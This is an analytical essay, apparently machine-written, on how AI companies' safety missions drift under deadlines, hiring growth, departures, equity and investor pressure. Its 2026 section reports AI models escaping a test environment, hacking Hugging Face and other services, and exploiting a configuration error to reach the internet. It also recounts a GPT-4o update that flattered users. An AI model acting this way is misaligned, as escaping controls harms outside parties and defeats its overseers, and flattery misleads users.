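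*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how this happened at NASA. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas wear away the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage looked more acceptable. The launch schedule had slipped several times, and the burden of proof had reversed, so that anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The night before Challenger's last flight, the booster manufacturer's engineers argued against launching in freezing weather, but managers overruled them. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe.

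Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a product decision and a deadline can reinforce each other. When Airbus announced a competing aircraft, Boeing chose to modify the 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new plane. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, engineers gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change and found it acceptable. One plane crashed in 2018 and another in 2019 after faulty sensor data triggered the software. By then, switching to a new design would have meant discarding years of work.

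A similar process at an AI company might start with a four-week safety test. A deadline forces the team to finish in three weeks, and the release goes well, so the plan for the next model allows three weeks. If each of three successive releases cuts the time by a quarter, the last test takes about 1.7 weeks (4 × 0.75³). The company has lost more than half of its testing time, although no manager approved cutting more than a quarter at once.

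The releases without an accident are weak evidence that the cuts to testing were safe. Suppose the full test leaves a 1% chance of a serious accident per release and the shorter one leaves 3%. Three releases in a row would pass without an accident about 97% of the time with the full test and about 91% with the shorter one, so three successes hardly help show whether the risk has tripled.

Barkett and colleagues call this error false assurance from prior success, and count it as one of four mechanisms behind the disasters they study. The others are schedule pressure, organisational structures that stop warnings from reaching people who could act on them, and weakened outside oversight. They argue that all four are visible at frontier AI developers, which mostly write and enforce their own safety rules. Even a small safety startup with one large customer could face false assurance and schedule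 pressure.

The paper's evidence for AI is much thinner than its evidence for aircraft. Barkett and colleagues chose cases that had ended in disaster, which show how standards can slip but not how often slipping leads to an accident. They also cite a review that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, but the review collected studies that had already applied the concept. They write of their own argument that "consistency is not proof", since a company that revises its safety rules may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To tell which, they suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitors' actions, which would point to slipping standards.

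### Evidence of shortened testing

The best public evidence that AI companies have shortened their testing comes from 2024 and 2025. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* (2025) collected several examples, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals. OpenAI had reportedly cut the time for safety testing from months to days. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for earlier models, and that its evaluation was too limited to support robust conclusions about what the two models could do. OpenAI had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on earlier versions of o1, a model released in 2024, and not on the final version.

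OpenAI disputed what this meant. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told CNBC that testing took less time because it had become more efficient. A spokesperson said the company had assigned more staff and computing infrastructure to it. Heidecke also said the tested versions of o1 were nearly final and the later changes were too minor to require new tests. These claims could all be true. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so the number of days is a poor measure of quality. But OpenAI's efficiency does not explain why an outside tester had too little time to reach firm conclusions.

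OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clearer case, because the company admitted the mistake. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no measurements to support this. Those who favoured release had data showing that users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days and wrote that launching it had been "the wrong call". The decision to release it resembles the reversed burden of proof at NASA, although the stakes were far lower and OpenAI corrected the error quickly.

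Google, which was not founded to make AI safer, did something similar when it released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's limitations and safety tests. Google published an incomplete card on 16 April and added the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April. Competition can evidently put pressure on safety procedures at companies with very different origins, so a rushed test at OpenAI does not by itself prove that OpenAI has lost its mission. But it does suggest that OpenAI's safety mission gave less protection against deadlines than its founders might have hoped.

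### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work for safety reasons, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of falling standards. In July, its AI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, along with four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it had halted some training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold, while smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

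OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

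OpenAI announced the restart of model training on 23 October and said it had barred internet access for frontier training. A day earlier, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

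Both pauses followed incidents. The mission may still have affected how OpenAI responded, since another company might have fixed the immediate fault and kept training. But a company whose software breaks into other firms' systems would also have commercial reasons to stop, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in September that more investment in safety and security would let the company "continue to progress model capability a lot". On that view, a pause can serve both safety and capabilities.

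The August pause had a second cause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety policy. Pausing for this reason looks more like a safety plan working in advance, because the company is acting on its rules before the model does any harm. However, OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face incident at the time, so it is impossible to tell whether the evidence alone would have led to a pause.

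The pauses look like learning by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because they followed new information about safety. But NASA also grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger, so a pause after an accident doesn't show that standards were sound before it. OpenAI's monitoring before July did not cover every training run in which models used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

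A dispute in October raised doubts about whether such signals would be shared more freely in future. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. They said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and warned that their former colleagues would now be more cautious. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, and that it still intended to bring in outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public evidence does not show who is right.

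Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called for a slowdown in AI development in September. Calling for a slowdown commits a company to much less than delaying its own model. The strongest evidence that a mission affects a company's decisions would be a costly delay that began before anything had gone wrong, for a reason the company had written down in advance. A small startup can create the same kind of evidence by writing down the tests a product must pass before a customer sets the release date.

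## How hiring and departures change a company's culture

Most of the people who will apply a startup's release tests in three years do not work there yet. In the founder's account of drift, new people arrive at this stage and the work shifts toward capabilities. This can happen even if none of the newcomers opposes the mission. If many of them joined for the pay, the colleagues or the technology, they have less reason to object when other work replaces safety work.

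### The arithmetic of dilution

An employee is mission-motivated, for the purposes of this section, if reducing the risks of AI is a main reason for working at the company. The share of such employees a year from now depends on current staff, leavers and hires:

Next year's share = (mission-motivated staff now − mission-motivated leavers + mission-motivated hires) ÷ (all staff now − all leavers + all hires)

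A hypothetical company starts with ten employees, nine of them mission-motivated, doubles in size every year and loses nobody. If 30% of new hires are mission-motivated, the proportion of mission-motivated employees falls from 90% to 60% after one year (12 of 20), 45% after two (18 of 40) and 37.5% after three (30 of 80). If 60% of new hires are mission-motivated, the figures after each year are 75%, 67.5% and 63.75%.

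Even with the weaker hiring, the number of mission-motivated people rises from 9 to 30, so someone on the safety team could easily feel the mission is thriving.

When nobody leaves, each doubling of the company's size halves the gap between its share and the share among its hires. In the weaker case, that gap starts at 60 percentage points (90 − 30) and falls to 7.5 after three years. A company that grew by only 20% a year, with the same hires, would still have about 65% after three years. Its share would eventually approach 30% too, because the growth rate affects only how quickly the share moves toward that of the hires.

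Real companies also lose people, and some newcomers come to care about the mission after they join. The table adds these effects one at a time. The company hires enough people to replace those who leave and still double in size.

| Assumptions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of hires share the mission, nobody leaves | 75% | 67.5% | 63.8% |
| 30% of hires share the mission, nobody leaves | 60% | 45% | 37.5% |
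| 30% of hires, and 10% of all staff leave each year | 57% | 42.2% | 35.5% |
| 30% of hires, and 20% of mission-motivated staff but 10% of others leave | 53.9% | 38.8% | 32.6% |
| 30% of hires, nobody leaves, and 20% of existing staff without the mission adopt it each year | 61% | 49.4% | 44.8% |
| 30% of hires, nobody leaves, and 50% of existing staff without the mission adopt it each year | 62.5% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

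While the company keeps doubling each year, the mix of people it hires has the largest effect on the share of staff who are mission-motivated. Raising the mission-motivated share of hires from 30% to 60% increases that share of staff by 26 percentage points by the third year. If half the unconvinced staff adopt the mission each year, it increases by 16 points. Doubling the rate at which mission-motivated people leave lowers it by only about three points, because at least seven in eight employees in year three joined during those three years.

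Departures matter more once growth stops. If a company stays the same size, 30% of its replacement hires share the mission, and employees who share it leave at twice the rate of everyone else, they will eventually make up about 18% of the staff instead of 30%.

Every employee counts equally in these figures, but a safety lead who can stop a release may matter more than twenty sympathetic engineers. The figures are also based on a fixed hiring mix, although the people already at a company affect who applies and who gets an offer.

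### Research on selection and socialisation

In the 1980s, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction–selection–attrition model, in which people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, the organisations choose applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over time the staff become more alike. Schneider thought this was dangerous, because an organisation full of similar people would be slow to notice changes around it and might stagnate.

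Whether the theory predicts drift in a safety startup depends on how outsiders see the company and who chooses new hires. A team of safety enthusiasts should attract more of them, but once a startup is famous for its product, it attracts people who like the product. If engineers hired to serve customers then interview the next engineers, the staff could grow more alike around a purpose other than safety.

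An early experiment found little sign of the attraction part of the cycle. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, gave 211 students a personality test covering 14 needs, such as achievement or the company of others. The students then watched videotaped job interviews for two imaginary employers, one that rewarded individual performance and one that favoured cooperation, profit-sharing and long-term employment. Both employers offered every student a job at similar pay, and each student had to choose one.

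The two groups hardly differed in personality, though they should have if people sort themselves that way. Students who chose the individualistic employer scored slightly higher on need for achievement, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. All 14 scores together correctly matched about 60% of students to the employer they chose, which was within the range of chance.

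The test has limits, some of which Bretz and colleagues point out. Most of the students had never held a full-time job, and the employers differed mainly in how they rewarded people. Neither employer had a social mission, so the result doesn't show that a company's stated purpose fails to attract people who believe in it. Later research gave more direct support to the broader claim that organisations become more homogeneous, but the evidence that founders shape them for the long term in this way remained indirect.

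In 1991, Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published a computer simulation that combined hiring, socialisation (the process by which newcomers take on a group's values) and turnover. Each simulated employee had a score for how fully they had absorbed the culture. The cultures tended to settle at a stable level even as people came and went, much as the share in the table moves toward a fixed value.

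A later model by Carroll and Harrison, in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, lets every member of an organisation influence every other, with the strength of each tie changing with how culturally similar the two people are. This implies that when a company doubles every year, its new hires, who make up half the staff, may learn the culture mainly from each other if they resemble one another more than they resemble the founders.

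The table's assumption that a fixed proportion of unconvinced staff adopt the mission each year is therefore probably too generous. If the yearly conversion rate is instead half the share of colleagues who already believe in the mission, a company with 90% believers converts 45% of the others in the first year. By the third year the rate falls to 26%, and the company ends that year with about 47% believers, compared with 54% under the fixed rate. Weak hiring lowers the share of believers directly and also leaves fewer people to persuade the next group.

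Both simulations work out the consequences of their assumptions and are not evidence about what happened at a particular company. Neither includes a leader addressing everyone at once, which is how Anthropic has tried to solve the problem.

### Why safety startups hire for capability

Founders rarely intend to dilute their company's mission, but the work is urgent and few people can do it, so they hire those who can. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, writes in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that growing quickly "often makes it difficult to hire only mission-aligned people". In his own attempts to hire, he also found builders heavily underrepresented in the AI safety community, which has far more researchers and philosophers than entrepreneurs.

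Petersson still favours taking the risk. He treats a company's impact as its magnitude multiplied by its direction, and thinks some safety-minded people care so much about direction that they never achieve anything large. His formula rightly implies that a perfectly aligned team of three may change nothing. But if the direction is negative, more magnitude makes things worse, and he gives no way to tell how far a company can drift before growth stops being worthwhile.

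The order in which a startup fills jobs adds to the problem. The company in the previous section that sold a monitor to a bank needed engineers who had worked with banks, and might next need a salesperson banks trust. Few people with that experience will have spent much time thinking about deceptive AI. It is easier to postpone hiring researchers who have, because no customer is waiting for their work.

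Screening for the mission also takes time. If a startup must interview 20 engineers to find one who is good enough, and 30% of the good ones share the mission, it needs about 67 interviews per hire. At three hours of staff time per interview, ten such hires would take about 2,000 hours, compared with 600 if it hired on skill alone. For a company of ten people, that is roughly 10% of everyone's working year instead of 3%.

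Qualified employees are scarce even for a rich company. Anthropic described competition for them as exceptionally intense in its filing for an initial public offering (IPO), according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The company had more than 600 open roles and offered senior software engineers base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000. Salaries that high make it hard to tell whether applicants are drawn by the mission or the money.

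In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic screens every candidate with a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would react if Anthropic gave up on AI for the sake of safety and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could affect revenue. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the process, although Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company has held culture interviews since its first day.

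Candidates can prepare for such questions, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching, though mostly for technical interviews. Suppose 100 able candidates apply, 30 of whom share the mission. If interviewers pass 27 of those 30 and only 14 of the other 70, 66% of those who pass share the mission. If the other 70 learn what interviewers want to hear and half of them pass, the figure falls to 44%, which is still better than 30% but loses much of the benefit. Such questions may also screen out honest people. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

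Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source who spoke to Mills. Anthropic had not commented publicly on these reported discussions when Eastern Eye covered them in *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles to questioning Anthropic's*. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* that by December Amodei was asking new hires to tell rival companies why they had turned them down. If he does have these doubts, Anthropic's mission screening has not satisfied the person in charge of it, even though it is among the best-resourced attempts.

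### Who left OpenAI, and what they said

OpenAI has lost safety-minded staff in several waves. In 2020 a group that included Dario and Daniela Amodei quit, and seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic the following year. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with a technology as powerful as AI.

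There were other motives. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises an account by Keach Hagey, Sam Altman's biographer. Hagey found plenty of evidence of real disagreement over safety, but also of personal slights and power struggles, especially between Dario Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

A group departure changes a company's culture more than the same number of people leaving one at a time, because the company has no time to replace them. If 40 of a company's 100 employees share the mission and 10 of them leave together, the share drops at once from 40% to 33%. The company also loses people who would have interviewed and trained the next hires.

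In May 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's superalignment team, resigned within hours of each other. According to *AI's Safety Brain Drain*, Memorandum's newsletter overview of departures from AI companies, Leike said publicly that he was concerned product development was taking priority over safety. But Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. The company dissolved Leike's team.

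Others who left in this period had various complaints. William Saunders, a safety researcher, shared the worry about products taking priority. Miles Brundage, who headed policy research, cited constraints on publishing, and the economist Tom Cunningham had said he was uncomfortable with the direction of his team's work. Lists of departures tend to group these complaints together, but only some were about safety work losing priority. A researcher could, for example, object to publishing limits at a company that was very careful about its models.

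In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in a *New York Times* article criticising OpenAI's move into advertising. News also emerged that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which the company called a routine reorganisation, and had dismissed a vice-president of product policy after disagreements over a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The timing of the dismissal doesn't show that the disagreements caused it. There was also the disputed firing of three safety employees in October.

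Dissolving a team can change a company's culture without changing the share of mission-motivated staff. The researchers may keep their jobs and continue similar work in other groups, so the company can reasonably call it a reorganisation. But they now report to managers with other goals, and no senior leader has the job of arguing for their computing power. Dissolving two teams responsible for safety or the mission in under two years is a stronger sign of drift than any single resignation, though figures on what the former members did next would strengthen the evidence.

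### Anthropic's growth and its internal culture

Anthropic had about forty employees when Ivan Vendrov joined in a junior role in October 2022. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes a lunch at which someone remarked that they were all there because they worried about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. A teammate replied that some of them were there because the technology was really cool. After an awkward pause, the subject changed.

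Vendrov expected to help decide how Anthropic could put its models to beneficial use, but found that the company had mostly decided already. It was pursuing "boring use cases" such as automated customer support to earn revenue, raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. When he told his manager that he couldn't work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working longer hours to fit them in as well. Vendrov warns that he wrote from memory about a few emotionally intense months, but his account suggests that product needs were competing with other work, and that motives were mixed, well before the company became large.

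Four years later, Nolan put the staff at more than 5,000. Other published estimates are lower. In October, Quiroz-Gutierrez gave 3,500 in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, and another estimate that autumn was 2,500. Even at 2,500, the forty people of October 2022 would make up less than 2% of the company if all of them had stayed. The original team's motives therefore have almost no effect on the average motives of today's staff, which depend on whom Anthropic hired afterwards and whether those people took up the mission.

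According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had sought to get AI companies to compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision. These five accounts can show that the strain existed but not how widespread it was.

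Two resignations in 2026 attracted the most attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell post, which described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society at large, and in the organisation, which constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. The Decoder takes this to suggest that Anthropic had moved away from its founding principles. That is a fair reading, but Sharma's words could also describe an organisation that often resists the pressure, and the quoted passage doesn't mention any specific decision he thought was wrong.

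The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He warned that some people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. On the day of Anthropic's IPO in November, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful successors by themselves.

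Dario Amodei responded to Coxon's resignation with his September essay, which called for an industry-wide slowdown and independent evaluators inside AI companies. At the IPO he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. The Los Angeles Times also cites a METR report which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Coxon objected to the pace itself, so a culture where everyone talks sincerely about safety would not have answered the objection.

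There is good evidence that people at Anthropic talk about its safety mission. Amodei has said he spends a third, perhaps 40%, of his time on the company's culture. Every two weeks he speaks to the staff for about an hour from a three- or four-page document, and he answers questions in writing between talks. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he thinks the company has done an "extraordinarily good job" of making everyone feel the mission. Boris Cherny, a lead engineer, told a Bloomberg Opinion columnist that anyone there, if asked privately, would say they had come to make AI safe. The column, *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety*, appeared when the company had roughly 2,000 employees.

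Some outsiders worry that this has worked too well. *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an NDTV opinion column, reports that former employees said colleagues found the company's view on existential risk hard to contradict. This is close to the danger Schneider foresaw. If everyone shares one theory of how to make AI safe, fewer people are likely to notice when the theory is wrong.

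A company's culture also depends on what newcomers learn about its mission. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that a former employee told the *Washington Post* that many staff think acquiring more power is the responsible thing for the company to do, because they believe they are building AI for the benefit of all humanity. Someone who holds that view can support training the next, larger model as a safety measure. Anthropic could then keep a very high share of mission-motivated staff while its work moved further into capabilities. The composition model would miss this change because it measures only how many staff believe in the mission, not what they think the mission requires.

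### Judging a culture by its leavers

Much of this evidence comes from people who quit, and they are not a representative sample. People who leave over safety have more reason to explain their departure publicly than people who leave for a shorter commute. Current staff may be bound by confidentiality, and they usually own equity, so criticizing the company could cost them money. Large companies would also have more public critics than small ones even if their cultures were identical. If 10% of staff leave each year and one in a hundred of those speaks out, a company of 5,000 will have five public critics a year, and a company of 50 will have one every 20 years.

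The people who stay are a biased sample too. If those who lose faith in the mission tend to leave, nearly everyone who remains will say it is intact, so Cherny's confident prediction about his colleagues could be true even at a company that had driven out its doubters. The accounts of senior people who leave deserve more weight than those of an average employee, because Sharma and Leike led the teams whose priorities were at issue and saw decisions that most employees didn't.

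According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Those figures imply that about 11% of these employees left Anthropic each year and about 18% left OpenAI. Engineers were also eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. This suggests that morale at Anthropic had not collapsed, at least up to 2025, but people stay at successful companies for many reasons, including shares that are rising in value.

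Anthropic reported 1% "regrettable attrition" for the year to September 2026 in its IPO filing, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* profile. Companies generally use that phrase for the departure of people they wanted to keep. The employer decides which departures count, so the figure could stay low even if safety researchers left at a high rate, as long as managers did not regret losing them.

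Counts of departures also leave out arrivals. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had led research on the risks of advanced AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had gone to Anthropic earlier. A move like Schulman's can lower the share of safety-minded staff at OpenAI while raising it at a rival.

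To settle whether hiring and departures have changed its culture, a company could publish departure rates for its safety staff and for everyone else, along with how many of its new hires had worked on safety before. An outside body could interview departing employees in confidence, including those who had no complaint. A startup of ten people can use a simpler method. The founders can write down why each person joined, ask again a year later, and compare the answers before deciding whom to hire next.

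## How equity, investors and suppliers change its incentives

Someone who joined a company to reduce the risks of AI may still hesitate to support a delay that would cost her half a million dollars. Investors and suppliers who own part of the company face the same choice with more money at stake. Economists have worked out how financial pressure can change a company even when most of its owners would rather it didn't, an effect they named amoral drift.

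### Why owners sell to a bidder they dislike

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, imagine a founder who sells all her shares to the public. A new board then chooses between running the business cleanly and running it in a dirty way that earns more but harms people outside the company. In their example, reading the figures as millions, the clean company makes $100 million and causes no pollution. The dirty one makes $150 million but causes $60 million of damage, so it leaves society $10 million worse off than the clean one.

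Shareholders in the model care about this damage, but only if they feel responsible for it. Each gives it a weight between 0 and 1, written λ, and votes for the clean company if:

profit when clean > profit when dirty − (λ × damage)

Here, shareholders vote for the clean option if 100 > 150 − 60λ, which holds when λ is above 5/6. This means a dollar of damage to other people must bother them more than losing about 83 cents of profit.

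Suppose all the shareholders pass that test, and a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any number of shares at a price that values the company at $120 million. He announces that if he gets more than half, he will force the remaining owners to sell at a $110 million valuation. One shareholder has a stake worth $1,000 while the company stays clean. If she sells to the bidder, she gets $1,200. If she holds out and the bid succeeds, she gets $1,100. If the bid fails, she still does better by selling, because she can buy the same stake back on the market for $1,000.

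She gains by selling either way, and her stake is too small to decide the outcome, so she hardly feels responsible for the pollution. The other shareholders reason the same way. The bidder pays $120 million for a company that can make $150 million, even though its owners would have rejected his plan in a vote.

A clean company with a low share price invites a takeover bid, so directors who want to keep control choose the dirty option themselves, and the company drifts even if no bidder appears. Nobody has a matching incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because a benefactor would have to pay $150 million for a company that would be worth $100 million once clean.

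Hart and Zingales concede that US law now blocks much of this route. Delaware courts have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many companies also have "poison pills", defences that in effect make a bidder win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price.

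Whether the drift occurs also depends on how shareholders judge right and wrong. According to ProMarket, it follows if they judge an action only by its consequences. A shareholder who followed Kant's rule of acting only as she would want everyone to act could refuse to sell. Hart and Zingales note in *The New Corporate Governance* that, in practice, some shareholders do press companies to give up profit for environmental or social reasons.

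Their 2017 paper leaves open the difficult case in which a clean company loses its customers to a dirtier rival, so that staying clean might increase the total damage. AI developers face a version of this problem when they argue that a careful company should stay at the frontier because a careless one would otherwise take its place. Shareholders and staff can believe this argument sincerely, but it also favours the more profitable choice.

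### When employees and suppliers become owners

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies for years, so no hostile bidder could buy them on the stock market. Both also limited shareholders' power over the board. A 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, argues that these protections miss the main source of pressure, which is "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers that the company cannot do without and that also hold a large stake in its future profits.

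An employee who earns only a salary usually wants a stable company, because she could lose her job if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. A supplier who is owed money also prefers a customer that avoids large risks. Equity gives both a share of the gains when a gamble succeeds. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, the employee can also cripple the company by leaving, and the supplier can do so by cutting off its computers.

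Startups create superstakeholders because they have little to offer except a share of the profits they hope to make. They rarely earn enough to match large companies' pay in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to a business that may not exist in three years.

That share can gain value very quickly. In February 2024, OpenAI employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter describes this as an increase of nearly 300%, but the increase was 176% ((80 − 29) ÷ 29). The new value was 276% of the old one, which may explain the mistake. An employee who started with $1 million in shares would have gained about $1.76 million in a year, if the company had issued no new shares.

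Owning equity could affect how employees view a delay for safety testing. In May 2024, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, Anthropic advertised an administrative job with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, plus equity. Suppose someone at a similar company earns $165,000 and has shares worth $5 million on paper. The safety team asks for two more months to finish testing a model, and investors respond by valuing the company 10% lower. Her shares lose $500,000 in value, about three years' salary. A colleague with the same salary but no shares loses nothing and may welcome the extra time.

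Options can make recent hires even more sensitive to the share price. If shares are worth $100 and a new employee can buy them at $80, he would gain $20 on paper from each option he used now. A 10% fall in the share price would halve that gain to $10. For an early employee who can buy at $1, the same fall would cut the gain from $99 to $89, or about 10%.

These losses may be temporary. If the tests go well and the release succeeds, the valuation could recover before either employee can sell. A delay matters more when a share sale is only weeks away, because the buyer might withdraw.

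The shareholder in the takeover makes money by selling regardless of what the others do, but the employee loses money only if the delay happens. If her opinion has little influence on the decision, saying what she thinks puts little of her wealth at risk unless her managers punish her for it. The conflict is sharper for a research director or chief executive, whose support might decide the matter and whose stake is probably much larger.

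### What investors and computer suppliers want

Venture capitalists are closer to the shareholders in the original model, but they have their own reason to like risk. Their returns depend on one or two very large successes. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 startups. Each startup can follow either a careful plan that is certain to double the fund's stake to $10 million, or a risky plan with a 5% chance of making the stake worth $400 million and a 95% chance of losing it all.

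A fund with 20 companies would get back $200 million in total if they all followed careful plans. Risky plans, each with a 5% chance of success, would return $400 million on average, with a 64% chance that at least one company succeeds (1 − 0.95²⁰). The fund might reasonably prefer the risky plans, but each founder has only one company and would face a 95% chance of losing it.

The fund also can't lose more than it invested, unless a court holds it responsible for damage the startup causes. If it invested $5 million, it loses at most $5 million whether the startup goes bankrupt without harming anyone or its product causes $10 billion of damage. Investors therefore have little financial reason to pay to prevent the worst outcomes.

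A startup can take an enormous commercial risk without endangering the public. If it bet on an unproven tool for detecting deception and failed, the public would be no less safe. Experienced investors can also improve a young company by asking hard questions about its plans. A venture fund is most likely to cause trouble when a company would need to do capabilities work to become very successful, as might be true of the testing firm that could sell its tasks as training material.

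Suppliers of computing power have a more direct hold over frontier developers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Much of Microsoft's investment is believed to have come as credit for using those servers. Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, which made it a distributor as well as an investor and supplier.

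In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). If Anthropic spread those purchases evenly over five years, it would owe $500 million a month. If it delayed a new model by three months, it would still owe $1.5 billion for that period, although older models would continue to bring in revenue.

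Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. With several suppliers, Anthropic can probably refuse any one of them more easily than OpenAI could in 2023. But it still has to pay them all, and they all gain if it grows.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The superstakeholder argument rests mainly on what happened at OpenAI over five days in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders to answer to. On Friday 17 November, four of its directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications" with it but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day, and the board made the chief technology officer,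 Mira Murati, interim chief executive.

Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion, received almost no warning. Other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, began working to bring Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman and Brockman spent Sunday negotiating at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Microsoft also assured OpenAI's employees it had jobs for all of them.

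On Monday, OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reports that more than 500 people had signed by that morning. In the end, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) had signed. They included Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

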